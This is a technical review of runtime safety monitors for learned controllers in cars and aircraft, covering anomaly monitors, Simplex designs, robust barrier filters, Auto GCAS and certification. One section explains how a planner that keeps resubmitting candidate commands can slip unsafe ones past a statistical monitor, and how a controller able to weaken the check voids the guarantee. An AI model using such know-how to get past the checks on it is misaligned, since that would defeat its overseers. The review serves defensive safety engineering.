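A large model that processes images and text might recognise dangers that a strangeness score would miss, such as a traffic light carried as cargo on a lorry. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such a model to check the road scene once or twice a second and hand over to a fallback if it finds an anomaly. The seven-billion-parameter model they used initially took about 25 seconds per image. More efficient software and lower numerical precision reduced this to about half a second on a powerful graphics card.

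*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's behaviour instead of the scene. A car should stop for a charged fire hose lying across its lane but not for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. Both scenes are unusual, and the car can respond rightly or wrongly to either. The monitor first determines what the scene requires, without using the end of the clip, and then compares this with what the car did. The researchers tested it on computer-generated videos against a version that judges the whole video in one step.

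| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on normal video | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues, 16-bit model | 51 of 66 | 84 of 180 | 0.49 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 4-bit model | 7 of 66 | 18 of 180 | 0.44 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues, one step | 59 of 110 | 9 of 125 | 61.8 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues, two steps | 85 of 110 | 15 of 125 | 46.9 s |

The half-second monitor is fast enough for hazards that develop over several seconds, but it flagged 47% of normal clips. If it flagged ordinary driving at the same rate and checked every two seconds, as in the test, it would raise 840 false alarms an hour. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several detections in a row. This would help less than it seems to, because consecutive five-second clips overlap and the monitor may make the same mistake on each.

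Runwal and colleagues set a target that at least 80% of alarms be genuine, and consider it met because 83% were genuine in a test on still pictures, 79% of which showed road damage. On video, only 38% of alarms were genuine, and the share would be lower still on real roads, where hazards are rarer. Compressing the model to 4 bits did no harm on still pictures, but on video the compressed version missed 89% of hazards. They conclude that their monitor must not be the only safety layer.

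The two-step monitor raised fewer false alarms, but it is far too slow to control a car. In a variant of the test, it took 46.9 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels about 700 m. It also judges an action that the car has already taken, so it is better suited to reviewing recorded drives. In the same variant, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

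A confidence value from a large model is not a calibrated probability either. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), four models rated the same driving case and gave 5%, 6%, 10% and 90% confidence that it was anomalous. Using a calibration set to turn such ratings into p-values could limit false alarms, but it would not make the models better at finding hazards.

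Zheng and colleagues recommend using large models as assistants and independently checking their outputs wherever engineers can formally specify a correct output. This is difficult for a monitor of this kind because the check would need a specification of what the car should do. Engineers turn to a large model for the fire hose and the billboard because they have no simple specification for those cases.

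## When the monitor depends on imperfect sensing

An alarm about an unfamiliar image indicates that a network's estimate may be wrong but does not supply a better one. The monitor still needs a position, a speed and a distance to the nearest obstacle, and the safety proofs for switching and filtering assume that these values are correct. On many vehicles, they come from the same cameras and networks that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

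### A separate detector with known limits

One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts from four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that US investigators had reported on. In three, the car did not detect a lorry, trailer or crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of the person.

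They therefore reduced the monitor's task to detecting solid obstacles in the car's way and estimating their distance. The monitor does not need to identify them. Underestimating the distance only slows the car down, so the strict error limit applies to overestimates.

Their detector uses lidar and a handwritten algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams, and the algorithm calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring beams hit. The slope is close to 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a car. The algorithm reports an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next.

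The algorithm is simple enough that some of its properties can be proved. Suppose two beams hit a vertical obstacle. The slope changes from 0° on the road to some intermediate angle at the first point on the obstacle, and then to 90°. At least one of these changes must be 45° or more, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle.

The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller for detection to be certain. For obstacles of a given height, this fixes a distance *D* within which the car can always detect them and stop. If the car brakes at *a* after a delay *L*, its highest safe speed is

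*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² and must detect the 0.75 m-high back of a saloon car. This corresponds to a *D* of about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. They assumed a delay of 10 ms, but their slowest measured computing times add up to 48 ms, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

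In simulation, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the monitored car did as well as one that braked from the first moment, but above the limit it crashed more often. They also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two objects, which left no real misses. This is good evidence for clear weather, but weaker than 7,565 separate cases would be, because many of them show the same vehicle in successive frames.

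The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and the monitor can only brake. Weather is a greater restriction. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 100 m then falls to 10 m in haze, where the safe speed is about 12 m/s, and to 1 m in dense fog, where it is about 3.6 m/s. The car also has to measure the visibility to know which limit applies.

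### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A detector of this kind cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, reduces this problem by giving the monitor the lane boundaries the learned software found. When the learned software misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further to the side.

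Safety standards normally keep unverified outputs of this kind out of a monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* sets out when an exception is acceptable. Engineers draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread from the first to the second. The graph must have no loops, and all its paths must end in a single planning or control function. A monitor that checks the obstacle detector may use the output of another learned function only if no path connects that function with the obstacle detector in either direction.

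Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could corrupt both the detector and its monitor. The condition also excludes functions that use the detector's output, since feeding their results back to the monitor would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

The safety guarantee still holds because it covers only cases where the obstacle detector alone fails. The lane boundaries are then correct, so the monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane. If lane detection fails, the car may steer into oncoming traffic whatever the monitor does about obstacles. Every design of this type already relies on the brakes, and *Synergistic Simplex* compares relying on lane detection to that.

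The drawback of letting the monitor use the lane boundaries is a higher risk when both functions are faulty. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe plan, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. If both functions are faulty, the probability of an unsafe plan is *f*₁ when the monitor does not use the lane boundaries, and *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂*f*₃ when it does. *Synergistic Simplex* calls the increase marginal, but its size depends on the three probabilities. If we assume *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5, the probability of an unsafe plan rises from 20% to 56%.

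Double failures may also be more common than independence would imply. Two functions can fail from the same cause, such as glare or a fault in a step that feeds both, even if neither feeds the other. In the driving tests, a single end-to-end model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data.

In a small test of ten simulated runs with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the car with the original monitor completed the route once, and the car with lane information completed it seven times. Neither car hit anything. Without a monitor, the learned software finished all ten runs, but it collided every time when the obstacle was in its own lane. The researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct, so the tests measure the benefit of sharing lane information but not the added risk.

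When the monitor rejects a command, it can also send the learned software the constraint that the command would have broken, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and request a new command. It brakes only if it rejects the new command too. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

### Widening the margin to cover the error

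Engineers can allow for an imperfect estimate by enlarging the monitor's margins. If the taxiing aircraft's satellite-derived position can be wrong by up to 2 m, its envelope has to lie 3.5 m inside the runway's edge instead of 1.5 m. A wide runway has room for this, but the delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its path, and with a 2 m error no measured position could confirm that it does.

A safety filter can build the error into its barrier inequality. For the vehicle approaching the wall at a measured position of −8 and a speed of 3, the inequality was −6(1 + *u*) + *h* ≥ 0 with *h* = 7, which allowed an acceleration of up to 0.17. If the true position may be as close as −6, *h* may be only 3, and the filter must brake at 0.5 or more.

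*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced filters of this type for learned perception with a known error limit. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined the method with backup sets in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

The calculation is harder when the vehicle has to steer. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two ways existing filters fail. Some apply the inequality at the estimated state and subtract a margin, which can be too small when the error is large. Others accept only commands that are safe for every state within the error limits. These can leave the vehicle stuck in front of an obstacle, because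 it may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, and no single steering command suits both positions.

Rober and colleagues split the inequality into a part that depends on the command and a part that does not. Their filter evaluates the first part at the estimated state and takes the worst case over all possible states for the second, so it can commit to one side of the obstacle. Using the estimated state may let an unsafe command through, so a further calculation checks whether the chosen command is safe for every possible state. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that predicts the margin, which is faster but has no guarantee.

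They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The table shows results from 1,000 runs per filter at the higher of the two error levels they report for the quadrotor.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
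| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Command safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the part without the command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that accounts for every possible state was as safe as the new ones here, and its main disadvantage was computing time. In a simpler two-dimensional test, getting round the obstacle also took much longer with this filter.

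Rober and colleagues then tried the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned margin. A difference of this size could be due to chance. The researchers had also set the filter's error limit to cover both errors, which they already knew about.

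The maximum sensing error is rarely known for a real vehicle. When the shadow caused TaxiNet to estimate that the aircraft was 4 m left of the centreline, it was actually 4 m to the right, so the error was 8 m. A margin based on a 2 m limit would have been too small, and one based on 8 m would put the envelope 9.5 m inside the runway's edge.

### Acting on a belief about the state

Sometimes the error has no firm limit, and some errors are just more likely than others. An underwater vehicle may lose sight of another vehicle behind a cloud of bubbles, and its estimate of its own position may drift. A *belief* represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible states, which software often stores as a few hundred or thousand samples.

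Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, designed a filter that works on such samples. It calculates the safety margin for each sample and requires a positive value for the margin that separates the worst 10% of the samples from the rest, rather than for the average. It also applies a small correction because the number of samples is finite.

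In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a moving object. At the start, the object was probably in one area, but had a 15% chance of being in each of two others. With 5,000 samples, a filter that used the average margin led to 72 collisions in 100 runs, because good margins in the likely area outweighed bad ones elsewhere. A filter that used the worst 10% of margins led to one collision, and the vehicle reached the target in the other 99 runs.

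The belief can also be wrong. When the object moved 20% faster than assumed in the filter, collisions rose to 11 in 100 runs. Han and colleagues reduced them to one by allowing for a mismatch between the belief and reality, which with their settings meant using the worst 1% of samples instead of the worst 10%. Someone has to choose the size of the allowed mismatch beforehand, as with an error limit.

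### When the safety case can rest on the monitor alone

Engineers want to retrain the primary controller without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this is possible even though the monitor never has access to the true state. They also show that a common way of certifying monitors fails.

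In the flawed approach, engineers test the monitor on one proposed command at a time and show that it accepts an unsafe command at most, say, 5% of the time. Suppose a planner has ten possible manoeuvres, and each is unsafe if some quantity is zero or more. The true value is 1 for all ten, so they are all unsafe. The monitor measures each quantity separately, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and accepts a manoeuvre if the measurement is below −0.645. This happens only if the noise lowers the measurement by more than 1.645, which has a probability of 5%. The monitor therefore meets its limit for each manoeuvre.

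If sensor noise gives each unsafe manoeuvre a 5% chance of being accepted, and a planner submits up to ten of them until the monitor accepts one, the probability that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty manoeuvres, it is 92%. Learned planners routinely generate many candidates and try again after a rejection, so this can happen without a malicious planner. These figures assume that the measurement errors are independent. For ten manoeuvres, the probability would stay at 5% if the same error affected every measurement equally, and would rise to 50% if the errors never coincided.

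The monitor should instead determine the whole set of commands it would accept, and engineers should limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. A command is unsafe if it would break a rule or leave the backup unable to recover. Wan and colleagues prove that this approach is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe commands that holds for every controller, because the worst possible controller would issue an unsafe command whenever the set contained one.

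For the whole vehicle to be safe, three more conditions must hold. Every command must pass through the monitor, the controller must not be able to weaken the check (for example, through a rule that skips it when the network's confidence score is high), and the backup must have its own safety proof. The probability of breaking a safety rule during a mission is then at most the probability that the set is ever wrong plus the risk left over in the backup's proof, whichever controller is in charge.

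The monitor can compute which states are consistent with its measurements and accept only commands that are safe in all of them. Checking the commands is deterministic, so the only statistical risk is in the state estimate, which must be correct for all the variables at once. If a vehicle has thirteen state variables with independent errors and a 95% interval for each, all thirteen intervals contain the true values only about 51% of the time.

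This rule affects the other designs too. *Synergistic Simplex* requests a new command after a rejection, which is safe if its check never accepts an unsafe command, as the paper assumes. With a statistical check, each new attempt would add to the risk of accepting an unsafe command. The faster filters of Rober and colleagues evaluate a command's effect only at the estimated state, so they satisfy the rule only when the further calculation confirms the command, and the learned version has no such confirmation.

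Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can escape. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let *β* be the probability that the monitor refuses it in the safe case, *α* the probability that the monitor's accepted set contains an unsafe command in the other case, and *δ* a measure of how well the measurements distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

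*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If the shadow made a camera image from the right of the centreline identical to one from the left, *δ* would be 0 for a monitor that used only the camera. If the monitor accepted a right turn in 90% of the cases where the aircraft needed one, it would also accept a right turn in at least 90% of the cases where the turn led off the runway. An anomaly score calculated from the same image could not help. The monitor would need another sensor or would have to choose a command that is safe in both states, such as braking.

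### How shared failures add up

Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous cases also blind the monitor, those cases let through 50 dangerous commands per million hours and the remaining 95% let through 0.95, for a total of about 51.

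| Share of dangerous cases that also blind the monitor | Unsafe commands that get through per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |

Making the monitor ten times more reliable in the other cases would reduce the last figure only from 51 to about 50. Fog is a plausible shared cause because it can hide a pedestrian from the camera and shorten the lidar's range at the same time.

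Shared failures matter less if perception rarely fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car whose perception failures are rare. In this model, accident risk depends mainly on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, fails after perception has correctly detected a hazard. The result depends on the assumption that perception failures are rare, which developers would have to demonstrate for a real car.

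Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli simulated a car with a learned controller and a monitor that had its own lidar in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They recorded drives at several stages of the controller's training, then replayed the crashes with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds. Further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases it made the controller safer by itself but the car as a whole less safe.

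Further training can lead to more crashes even when it makes dangerous situations rarer, because it removes some hazards and may introduce others that the monitor handles less well. Say an early controller causes 100 dangerous situations over some distance and the monitor resolves 95 of them, leaving 5 crashes. A better controller causes only 40 over the same distance, but they are harder to detect and the monitor resolves 30, leaving 10 crashes. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call it "illusory" to multiply a controller's failure rate by a miss rate measured with an earlier version. The guarantee of Wan and colleagues avoids this problem because it limits the monitor's error for any controller, whereas a miss rate measured in tests is an average over the situations that one controller created.

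### What could count as evidence of independence

Engineers can begin by identifying what the controller and monitor share, such as sensors, power supply, maps, calibration and training data. Two driving systems running in parallel need the same check. The check can reveal a shared cause of failure but cannot show that none remains.

Measuring directly how often dangerous cases also blind the monitor takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 dangerous cases without the monitor being blinded once. At one dangerous case per 1,000 hours, that is three million hours of driving, or about 340 years for one vehicle. Simulation can produce the cases faster, but only from causes that somebody thought to include. Retraining the controller also changes which cases occur.

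Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, argue for the reliability of a two-channel system without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their argument applies when one channel is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults. According to the summary by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues in *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, the system's failure probability is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The bound allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does.

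If engineers could justify a 1% probability that the monitor is imperfect, at most ten of the example controller's unsafe commands would get past it per million hours. That is ten times the figure for independent failures, but it does not depend on how much the controller's and monitor's failures overlap, which nobody can measure.

The lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* is a good candidate for this argument because its central step is simple enough to prove correct, but the proof does not cover the later steps that filter noise and group points into objects. A claim of perfection would also have to exclude fog and surfaces that return no lidar signal, so the vehicle would need a reliable way to recognise those conditions.

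## Aircraft

The best-documented runtime envelope in service supervises human pilots rather than learned controllers. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter that is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force has flown it on the F-16 since late 2014. According to Air Force figures cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory spent nearly three decades on the research behind the system.

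### One manoeuvre, started as late as possible

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with an implicit safe set. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls up at about 5 g. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began this manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the manoeuvre begins when the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot flies it until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

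The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study to find this point, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Hobbs and colleagues describe the resulting measure, *time available*. It is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and grows the earlier the recovery starts. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance.

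A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves. Suppose an aircraft dives towards flat ground at an angle *γ* and a speed *V* of 200 m/s, and needs one second to roll upright. If it then pulls up at constant speed with a load factor *N* of 5, the height it loses during the pull-up is

(*V*²/*g*) ln[(*N* − cos *γ*)/(*N* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The table adds the height lost during the roll, and then the height lost in another 1.5 seconds of diving.

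| Dive angle | Least height for a recovery | Greatest height for a recovery that is not a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 m | 102 m |
| 30° | 234 m | 384 m |
| 60° | 653 m | 913 m |

In the 10° dive, the two heights are only 52 m apart. The combined error from the elevation data, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre has to be smaller than that. Otherwise, the system will sometimes start the manoeuvre too late or annoy the pilot.

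### Preventing collisions came third

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A failed navigation unit, for example, could cause harm by making the autopilot roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so tests of the hardware and software disable the automatic recovery if a subsystem it needs has failed. The recovery also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and landing, when the aircraft is too slow, and when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

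Each of these exceptions leaves some crashes unprevented. The argument for them is that pilots might otherwise turn the system off, and it would then prevent none. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough for pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 98% as the share of such crashes the system can prevent. If an earlier trigger raised this to 99% but annoyed pilots so much that they turned the system off on a tenth of flights, it would prevent only 89% of crashes. This assumes the crashes are spread evenly over all flights.

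The same ranking would not suit a learned controller. Earlier recoveries would not annoy a neural network, so the recovery could start sooner, although this would sacrifice some missions. Designers would have to reserve the override and the off switch for a human, because a guarantee that holds for any controller requires that the controller cannot weaken the check, as Wan and colleagues showed.

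### The recovery of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied country was practising air combat in an F-16 over Arizona with an Air National Guard squadron. In a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots (740 km/h), the trainee lost consciousness as blood drained from the brain. The aircraft then dived from over 17,000 ft (5,200 m) to below 8,000 ft (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds.

The instructor, in another aircraft, made three radio calls telling the trainee to recover, at 12,500 ft, 11,000 ft and 9,000 ft. An automatic voice in the cockpit also warned of the altitude. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft (900 m) above the ground. The trainee told Thuloweit about waking to the word "recover", being confused for a second and then pulling up. The aircraft was already rolling upright by then, and the trainee's pull added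 to the recovery.

The trainee could not respond to the radio calls or the voice warning while unconscious. A blackout of this kind lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At the rate this F-16 was falling, it would have hit the ground well before those 27 seconds were over.

### Counting the saves

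Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested it in 103 flights. According to Air Combat Command, the flights included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate under test conditions is below about one in 560 recoveries, with 95% confidence.

The most recent count comes from the manufacturer. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il on 2 December 2026. The US Air Force's counts also include the F-22. In April 2022, the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And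 Their Pilots* (2022). In November 2022, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022) gave the number of F-16s as 11 and quoted the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety as crediting the system with saving 15 lives.

Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Safety Center counted all three. Such disagreements are hard to settle because counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. The trainee in 2016, for example, did wake up and pull, so he might have recovered on his own. The totals also leave out false recoveries and recoveries that came too late. They show that the system has saved lives, but they don't measure how often it works when a pilot needs it.

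Other services are adopting Auto GCAS because of its record. Israel is fitting it to its F-16s. The US Navy's Super Hornets have a system that only warns the pilot, and the Navy told Congress that an automatic one could have prevented several fatal accidents over the past two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will now begin installing it.

### A learned controller on the runway

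Boeing and its partners ran early experiments with a learned controller in the first phase of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. They stayed on the ground, where an aircraft can simply stop. As in TaxiNet, a neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance architecture around Boeing's taxiing software, which Cofer presented in September 2020. It contained four monitors:

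| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity to get the cross-track error | Whenever it is available and more accurate than the vision monitor |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | If satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations to get the cross-track error | If neither of the other two estimates is available |
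| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help end a temporary intervention |

The system prefers estimates that drift more slowly. A steady error of 0.05 m/s in the measured velocity puts the satellite estimate off by 3 m after a minute, so the system resets that estimate whenever the vision monitor has a good view of the centreline. The inertial monitor integrates measured acceleration twice, first to get velocity and then position. A steady error of 0.01 m/s² therefore grows to 0.5 m in ten seconds and 18 m in a minute, so this monitor is useful only for short gaps.

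None of the first three monitors uses the network's estimate, so they avoid the weakness of relying on the component they are checking. They are not fully independent, though. The vision monitor also needs a camera, and if it uses the same one as the network, dirt on the lens could cause both to fail.

A contingency manager used the aircraft's present position and the position where it would stop to choose one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. SLOW was meant to avoid needless stops on the runway. With the braking assumed earlier, an aircraft at 5 m/s pointing 10° towards the runway edge moves 1.1 m closer to the edge while stopping, but only 0.27 m closer at half that speed. The slower aircraft can therefore safely continue at a position where the faster one would have to stop, which gives the network time to correct its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

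The Collins team trained the network badly to create defects. It trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. These defects were realistic, since changing light and shadow had caused many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found. In the runs Cofer showed, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

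Cofer's slides plot individual runs and give no success rates, so they show that the architecture can catch a bad network but not how reliably. The defects also favored the monitors, because the time of day affects a camera but not satellite navigation. A harder test would degrade the network and the preferred monitor together. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues commands, with a proof that it is correct. The proof covers the selection logic, but the accuracy of the position estimates still has to be measured.

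The partners also tested their methods on a small aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that when the software detected an obstacle during a live taxi test, it found a route round it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or obscured the view, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Steering round an obstacle is safe only if the software has located the obstacle and confirmed that the way round is clear, but it can stop the aircraft without this information.

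DARPA's programme manager said that important work remained before any of this would be ready for use. In the second phase, Cofer's group turned to collision avoidance in the air. A learned component proposed an escape route of five waypoints, and a monitor watched the other aircraft's track and could also check the proposed route. A conventional avoidance function was available as a baseline. The goal was to guarantee safe separation under assumptions about traffic behaviour. These are harder to justify than assumptions about a runway's edge, because another pilot may turn unexpectedly. The group also listed deciding whether to abandon a landing and whether to reject a take-off as further problems. Work on the runway continued at NASA with the R2U2 monitor.

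### Checking a landing from the image alone

An aircraft about to land cannot stop, and may have no other source of position as good as its camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a technique from satellite navigation, to this problem. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time, and with a fifth it can check whether the signals agree.

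In the landing system, the network locates several features in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. It is trained to produce realistic uncertainties as well as accurate locations. The monitor then checks whether a single aircraft position and orientation can explain all the feature locations.

For example, four points in an image supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. The two spare measurements allow a check. The software finds the position and orientation that fit best, and calculates

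*Q* = sum of (difference between measured and fitted coordinate / its uncertainty)².

If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, *Q* exceeds about 9.2 in only 1% of images. A larger value suggests that at least one point is wrong.

This check could catch a network that puts one corner of the runway in the wrong place, but it would miss an error that moves all the points consistently. If the network mistook a parallel taxiway of similar shape for the runway, some aircraft position would fit every point, and *Q* would be small. The monitor would need an independent position or a map to detect the mistake. The check also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. These may be too small in conditions unlike the training data, which would cause false alarms. If they are too large, the monitor would miss real errors.

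### What the ASTM standard requires

The architecture that Cofer presented follows ASTM's F3269-17. ASTM revised the standard in 2021 as F3269-21, and extended it from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general. The standard places the unverified "complex function", such as a learned controller, among several parts that developers have to assure:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data and passes it to the other parts
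- a safety monitor, which detects that the aircraft is about to leave its limits
- one or more recovery functions, which bring it to safety
- a switch, which selects the complex function or a recovery function.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this approach, which requires extensive verification of the backup controller, with designs that guarantee safety without trusting the backup. Black-Box Simplex is of the second type. Verifying the backup is manageable for a simple manoeuvre, such as braking on a runway or the roll and pull-up of Auto GCAS, but would be much harder if the backup had to land an aircraft in traffic.

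The parts have to be assured together as well as separately, because together they have to act in time. In the 60° dive from the earlier example, the aircraft loses 17 m of height for every tenth of a second between detecting the danger and starting to roll, and the envelope has to include this loss.

The recovery functions must also cover every hazard that the complex function could cause. An aircraft may need one recovery for the ground, another for other aircraft and a third for no-fly zones, and it may need more than one at once. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a hill just inside a geofence. Pulling up with level wings would take it over the hill but across the fence, and a level turn to stay inside the fence may hit the hill. Each recovery function could pass its own tests and still be the wrong choice here.

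Researchers are still studying how best to design several recoveries. One approach is to combine them. The Air Force's system for avoiding collisions between aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres, and an integrated version rules out those that would lead into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory said a gap in the data link between aircraft was the only technical obstacle to fielding the integrated system on the F-16 and F-35. The Pentagon projected that the integrated system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040.

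Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, studied a safety envelope for a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. One part of the envelope prevents collisions and another enforces a geofence. They started with a hazard analysis method that treats an accident as a failure of control, and so examines how the parts of a system interact as well as how each can break. This suits conflicts between components that each work as designed.

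### Certification of machine learning

Civil certification generally requires developers to specify an aircraft system's behaviour completely and verify it before the system operates. Collins Aerospace points out that military procurement refers to the civil process and so has the same limits.

Aviation authorities are still working out what to require of learned components. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance that year for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and in November 2025 published proposed requirements for trustworthy AI for comment. The joint industry standard, ED-324, is still a draft.

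The FAA distinguishes between networks that stay fixed in service and networks that keep learning. Engineers can test a fixed network in the form in which it will fly, but a network that changes in service may behave differently from the version they tested. A safety envelope covers both kinds if its proof does not depend on the primary controller. However, the rate at which a learning controller triggers the backup can change from one month to the next, which changes how reliable the backup needs to be.

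### Learned pilots in flight

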